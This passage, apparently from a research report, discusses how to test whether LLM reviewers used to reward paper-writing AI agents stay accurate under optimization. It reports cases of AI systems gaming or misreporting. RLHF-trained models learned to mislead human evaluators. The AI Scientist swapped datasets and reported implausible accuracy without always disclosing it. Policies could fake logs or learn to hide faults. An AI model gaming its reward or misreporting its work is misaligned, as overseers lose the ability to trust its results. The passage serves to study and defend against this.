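2. Generate drafts on the same topics at each checkpoint and have the reviewer score them all. Pick papers from the whole range of scores, with some extra ones from the top.
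3. Add human-written papers on similar topics, in the same format, from after the reviewer's training cutoff.
4. Have experts score every paper on the reviewer's own form, without telling them where it came from or what the reviewer gave it. Each expert reads papers from every group, so that a strict expert lowers all the averages alike.
5. Have the reviewer score the chosen papers again and use only the new scores, because a paper picked for its high score probably got a lucky one.
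6. For each group, report the level error, the correlation with expert scores, and the share of top-scoring papers that the experts would reject.

If the reviewer is less accurate on the untrained policy's papers than on human-written ones, optimization can't be the cause, but it probably is the cause of any drop in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next.

Including extra papers with very high or very low scores makes a reviewer look better at ranking, so the results need weighting to match the policy's usual mix of scores. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested its reviewer on 472 ICLR 2025 papers spread evenly over the rating scale, but a large proportion of the ratings in its training data fell between 5 and 6. The reviewer's correlation with human ratings would probably be lower on a typical batch of submissions.

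Scoring only the winners distorts the results in the other direction. Suppose the reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with expert scores across all of a policy's drafts, and experts read only the tenth it scores highest. The correlation among those drafts will be about 0.23, because the reviewer's scores for them are so similar. The reviewer will also seem to overrate them, since many were selected because it had scored them too high by chance. Anyone comparing these figures with an ordinary validation study would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had got worse.

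*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes a tool that helps people oversee large collections of generated papers. The tool displays an LLM reviewer's scores, and the paper suggests using them to focus human effort on borderline cases. That saves time, but a worthless paper with a very high score could go unread.

### How many expert reviews the test needs

For a single paper, the level error is the reviewer's score minus the expert's. Let σ be the standard deviation of this difference from paper to paper, and δ the change in its average that the testers want to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

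n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

papers. If σ is 1.5 points and δ is 1 point, n is about 35. To detect a change in correlation from r₁ to r₂, each group needs about

n = 3 + 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/(z₁ − z₂)²,

where z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For a fall from 0.5 to 0.3, that comes to about 276.

| Change between two groups | Papers needed per group |
|---|---|
| Level error grows by 1.5 points | 16 |
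| Level error grows by 1 point | 35 |
| Level error grows by 0.5 points | 141 |
| Undeserved top scores rise from 20% to 40% | 81, all top-scoring |
| Correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | 276 |
| Correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 997 |

Inflated scores are therefore much cheaper to detect than a loss of ranking accuracy. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) paid experts £51 in *PaperCritic* to compare two reviews of a paper, which they expected to take two to three hours. If a careful review costs about the same, comparing two groups of papers with one expert per paper would cost about £3,600 to detect a one-point change in average score and £28,000 to detect the fall in correlation to 0.3.

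The second figure is optimistic. If experts agree as weakly as ICLR's reviewers did before discussion, even a perfect reviewer would have a correlation of only about 0.42 with a single expert, so nobody could measure a starting correlation of 0.5. Averaging four experts per paper raises that limit to 0.68, but it also raises the cost to about £113,000. Experts with more time and clearer instructions would probably agree better, so fewer might be enough.

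Testers can save money by choosing papers only from the top and bottom tenths of the reviewer's scores. About 110 papers per group would then be enough to detect the same loss of ranking accuracy, if expert scores rise linearly with reviewer scores. Testers couldn't check that assumption, though, because they would have no papers from the middle of the range.

Comparing the reviewer's average score with the experts' at the start of training and again later shows whether the reviewer has become more lenient toward the policy's papers. Uniform leniency does no harm in training, but a reviewer that has become a point more lenient since training began would score a later draft above an equally good earlier one, so it has been rewarding something that experts don't value. The papers may still have improved. If the reviewer's average rises by two points and the experts' by one, the papers are better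 even though the reviewer has become a point more lenient. The comparison doesn't show whether the reviewer still ranks the current drafts well enough for further training to help.

### Experts can be misled too

Experts give more consistent answers to some questions than to others. Lee and colleagues compared their rubric-based grading of AI-written papers with scientists' own judgments. The two agreed in all 41 cases on whether a paper had followed the scientist's proposed research direction. On scientific quality and impact, they agreed in only about 69 per cent of the cases that the rubrics covered, with a wide margin of error. Lee and colleagues leave judgments of quality and impact to experts.

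Experts also agree fairly well on specific criticisms. Three experts judged 226 criticisms of seven ICLR submissions for Ryu and colleagues, and their judgments of whether a criticism was both correct and important had an average pairwise correlation of 0.60. The correlation between two reviewers' overall scores at ICLR 2026 was 0.18. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but asking experts narrow questions as well as for an overall score seems sensible. Their disagreements are also worth recording. Kim and colleagues warn their LLM grader that experts often disagree about a criticism, and ask it to predict whether two experts would disagree.

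Adding experts can reduce random noise, but it won't help if a polished paper misleads all of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether optimization can make outputs mislead people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model on a reward that imitates human judgments. The researchers used RLHF to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

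Training made the outputs more convincing but barely more correct. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
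| Questions, general preference reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard when checking the trained models' work. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few simple tests, which its wrong programs often passed.

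These evaluators had minutes, while an expert reading a paper has hours and usually knows the field better than they knew their material. The programming reward was also easy to game, since a program only had to pass the two simplest tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from using an imitation of human judgment as the reward, and an LLM reviewer trained to match human reviews is such an imitation.

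Experts gave CycleResearcher's invented results high soundness ratings, which is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly. Experts do sometimes notice the effects of optimization, though. In the study by Goel and colleagues, they noticed that the trained policy's plans were needlessly complex.

If optimization misleads experts as well as the LLM reviewer, both their scores will rise and the test will understate how much accuracy the reviewer has lost. So a growing gap between the scores is strong evidence of a Goodhart divergence, but a steady gap doesn't rule one out.

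### Checking the work behind a paper

Code and logs give an independent check on claims that nobody can verify from the text. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) measured how much code and logs help an LLM auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, find four faults in projects by two research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. There were 200 examples for each fault, and half of them contained it.

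| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Reporting a misleading metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it saw only the paper. It did much better with code and logs, catching 78 per cent of the faulty projects, but it still flagged 30 per cent of the clean ones. At those rates, if one project in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would actually be faulty. The researchers inserted some of the faults by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones.

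Some faults also arose naturally. The researchers gave the systems a dataset in which 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels were wrong, so accuracy should not have gone much above 80 or 70 per cent. The AI Scientist reported 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs, after replacing the data with a smaller or synthetic set. Its papers did not always disclose such changes.

Running the code again catches invented numbers, but it would also reproduce a result that depends on leaked or carefully chosen test data, so catching those faults takes new data. In another experiment, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* gave five candidates to the component that picks The AI Scientist's best experiment. The component never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results until the researchers swapped the test results to give that candidate the best one. It then chose that candidate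 49 per cent of the time. A system that selects experiments this way will report some results that are due to luck, and running the code again will reproduce them.

Fully replicating hundreds of papers would be expensive, but the transfer test could include a cheaper check in which experts score each paper from the manuscript, then score it again after seeing an audit of its code and logs. The drop between the two scores measures how much better the paper looks than the research behind it. If the drop grows from checkpoint to checkpoint, the policy is learning to hide faults from readers, even if LLM reviewer scores and the experts' first scores rise together.

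Developers can also include such an audit in the reward, so that a policy loses points for claims its logs don't support. This creates an incentive for honest reporting that a text-only reviewer can't provide. The logs have to come from software that the policy can't edit, because otherwise it could learn to fake them. Even then, the policy would be optimized against the auditor. This auditor missed 22 per cent of faulty projects, so the policy could learn to produce the kinds of faults it misses.

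### Reviewers that look harder

Several recent LLM reviewers are meant to examine papers more closely instead of only imitating human reviews and scores. Ryu and colleagues trained PaperCritic, a 4-billion-parameter model, to list problems that threaten a paper's main claims. Its reward is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its criticisms that LLM graders judge correct and important) and recall (the share of known problems that another LLM judges it to have found).

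| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| PaperCritic's base model, untrained | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |

These results come from 100 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023. GPT-5.4, which had also labelled the training data, did the grading, but PaperCritic kept its lead when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded instead. Seven experts each compared a PaperCritic review with one by DeepSeek, and five preferred PaperCritic's.

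PaperCritic is itself trained on the verdicts of LLM graders, and it exploits gaps in its reward just as a paper-writing policy might. When Ryu and colleagues stopped rewarding it for finding known problems, 65 per cent of its criticisms were good, but it found only 10 per cent of the problems. When they dropped the check for correctness, it found 53 per cent of the problems, but only 13 per cent of its criticisms were good.

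PaperCritic gives no overall score, so a developer using it as a reward would have to turn its criticisms into a number, for example by subtracting points for each one. This reward might encourage caution, because an author can answer a complaint about an unsupported claim by withdrawing the claim, whereas the reviewers that Li, Wang and colleagues tested lowered a paper's score when it claimed less. But a policy could also avoid criticism by making its claims vague. Another problem is that about half of the criticisms would be wrong or unimportant.

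*ProReviewer* returns a score. Its reviewer reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, open questions and findings, which it uses to choose what to read next. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite log entries. Two people checked 120 of these points from 30 papers. The cited entries supported 98 per cent of the points, and 87 per cent of the entries were faithful to the manuscript. Misread tables were among the most common mistakes.

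The log makes ProReviewer's reviews easier to check, but ProReviewer still misses most errors. On 115 papers that each contained one inserted logical error, it found 27 per cent of the errors. The next-best reviewer, which used The AI Scientist's review prompts with a model about 50 times as large, found 21 per cent. A version of CycleReviewer retrained on the same small model and data as ProReviewer found 2 per cent. ProReviewer sometimes recorded an error in its log but left it out of the review. It also reads only the manuscript, so it can catch an invented result that contradicts another part of the paper but not one that is consistent with the rest. Training a policy against it could therefore teach the policy to invent results that fit the rest of the paper better.

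InternReviewer looks for evidence outside the paper. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave it a tool for searching about 593,000 computer science papers. In each review, it could search only papers from at least 120 days before the submission deadline. These searches could expose a policy that repackages known ideas as new ones. Training rewards the reviewer for resembling human reviews and penalizes it for citing any reference its searches did not return. The penalty discourages invented references, but a real reference may still not support the criticism that cites it. The reward for resembling human reviews may also teach the reviewer to overlook what human reviewers overlook. Su and colleagues left out numerical ratings because the available ones were often recorded after the authors had replied and no longer matched the first reviews.

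Zeng and colleagues trained a model to match human ratings and combined it with a literature search. Without some initial training on existing reviews, the model rated everything around 6. When they rewarded only agreement with human ratings, the reviews also became generic, so they added a second LLM to judge the quality of the review text. This approach can reduce level errors on conference submissions, but generated papers may need a different correction.

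| Reviewer | Gives a score | Sees code and logs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | No | No | ICLR submissions and Nature-family papers |
| ProReviewer | Yes | No | ICLR 2026 submissions, and papers with inserted errors |
| InternReviewer | No | No | Conference papers held out from training |
| ReviewRL | Yes | No | ICLR 2025 submissions |

None of these studies reports a test on papers by research agents, let alone papers optimized against the reviewer. Better error detection on conference papers is a reason to try these reviewers on a policy's papers, but it doesn't establish that they will be accurate on them.

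### Panels and held-out reviewers

Averaging several reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of k reviewers has the same error variance, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging leaves a fraction

1/k + (1 − 1/k) × ρ

of that variance. With independent errors, five reviewers remove 80 per cent of it. The correlation of 0.49 between GPT-5.1's and Claude's scores for the same ICLR papers suggests an error correlation of very roughly 0.36, if about 0.2 of the 0.49 comes from a shared response to quality. Five such reviewers would remove only about half of the variance, and no number of them could remove more than 64 per cent.

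A policy can still exploit the shared errors that remain. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a similar pattern in simulations of AI-assisted research, where higher output offset random noise but errors became correlated and blind spots became shared.

Panels can still make a policy's task harder. When Yang and colleagues revised papers to raise one reviewer's scores, scores from a different company's reviewer rose only about 40 per cent as much on average. A developer could therefore use the lowest score on a mixed panel as the reward, so that a draft has to score well with every reviewer. But optimizing against the whole panel would favour changes that raise every reviewer's score, and the study didn't measure how large those gains would be because it targeted one reviewer at a time. A strict panel could also reject unusual work that a single reviewer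 would have recognized as good.

Developers can instead keep one reviewer out of the reward and use it only to monitor the policy. If scores from the training reviewer keep rising while those from the held-out reviewer level off, the policy may be exploiting something particular to the training reviewer. Goel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 this way.

The held-out reviewer should differ from the training reviewer as much as possible, ideally in its base model, training data and the evidence it sees. The second reviewer in the CycleResearcher study was too similar to the first. Disagreement between two reviewers is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence because both may be wrong in the same way. The held-out reviewer also loses some of its independence each time a developer uses its scores to choose a checkpoint or adjust the training.

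### Limiting optimization and retraining the reviewer

Limiting the policy's KL divergence from its starting point helps keep its papers similar to ones that experts can score before training begins. That makes earlier measurements of the reviewer's accuracy more relevant. The limit doesn't improve the reviewer, so it can't correct one that already misjudges the starting policy's papers.

Developers could use the checkpoint test to set the limit, stopping at the last checkpoint where expert scores were still rising. With 35 papers per group, the test would catch a large divergence but could miss a slow one, since detecting a half-point change takes about 141. The limit would apply only to the policy and reviewer tested.

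Retraining the reviewer on expert scores of the policy's papers addresses the distribution shift directly. If the policy has learned to add meaningless ablations, experts mark those papers down and the reviewer learns to do the same. The policy then trains against the updated reviewer. It may find a new weakness, so the process repeats.

The closest evidence on how many reviews retraining needs comes from a simpler task, rating short research ideas, where Gu and colleagues used 2,000 ratings per reward model. At £51 each, 2,000 expert reviews of full papers would cost about £102,000 per round of retraining. Adjusting a reviewer that already works reasonably well might take far fewer reviews, but nobody has measured how many.

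The choice of papers matters as much as their number. Experts would learn most about dangerous errors from the top-scoring drafts, but a reviewer retrained only on those might become worse at recognizing ordinary bad papers. Zeng and colleagues had a related problem with human-written papers, and gave more weight to those with very high or very low ratings so that their reviewer wouldn't give every paper a middling score. For a policy's papers, a sensible mix would include drafts from the whole range of scores and from earlier checkpoints, with extra ones from the top.

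Retraining also passes the experts' mistakes on to the reviewer. If experts score convincing fabrications highly, the updated reviewer will learn to reward them more reliably, so the experts need to see the code and logs before they score. Each round needs new test papers, because a reviewer's accuracy on papers it has trained on is weak evidence of how it will score the policy's next drafts.
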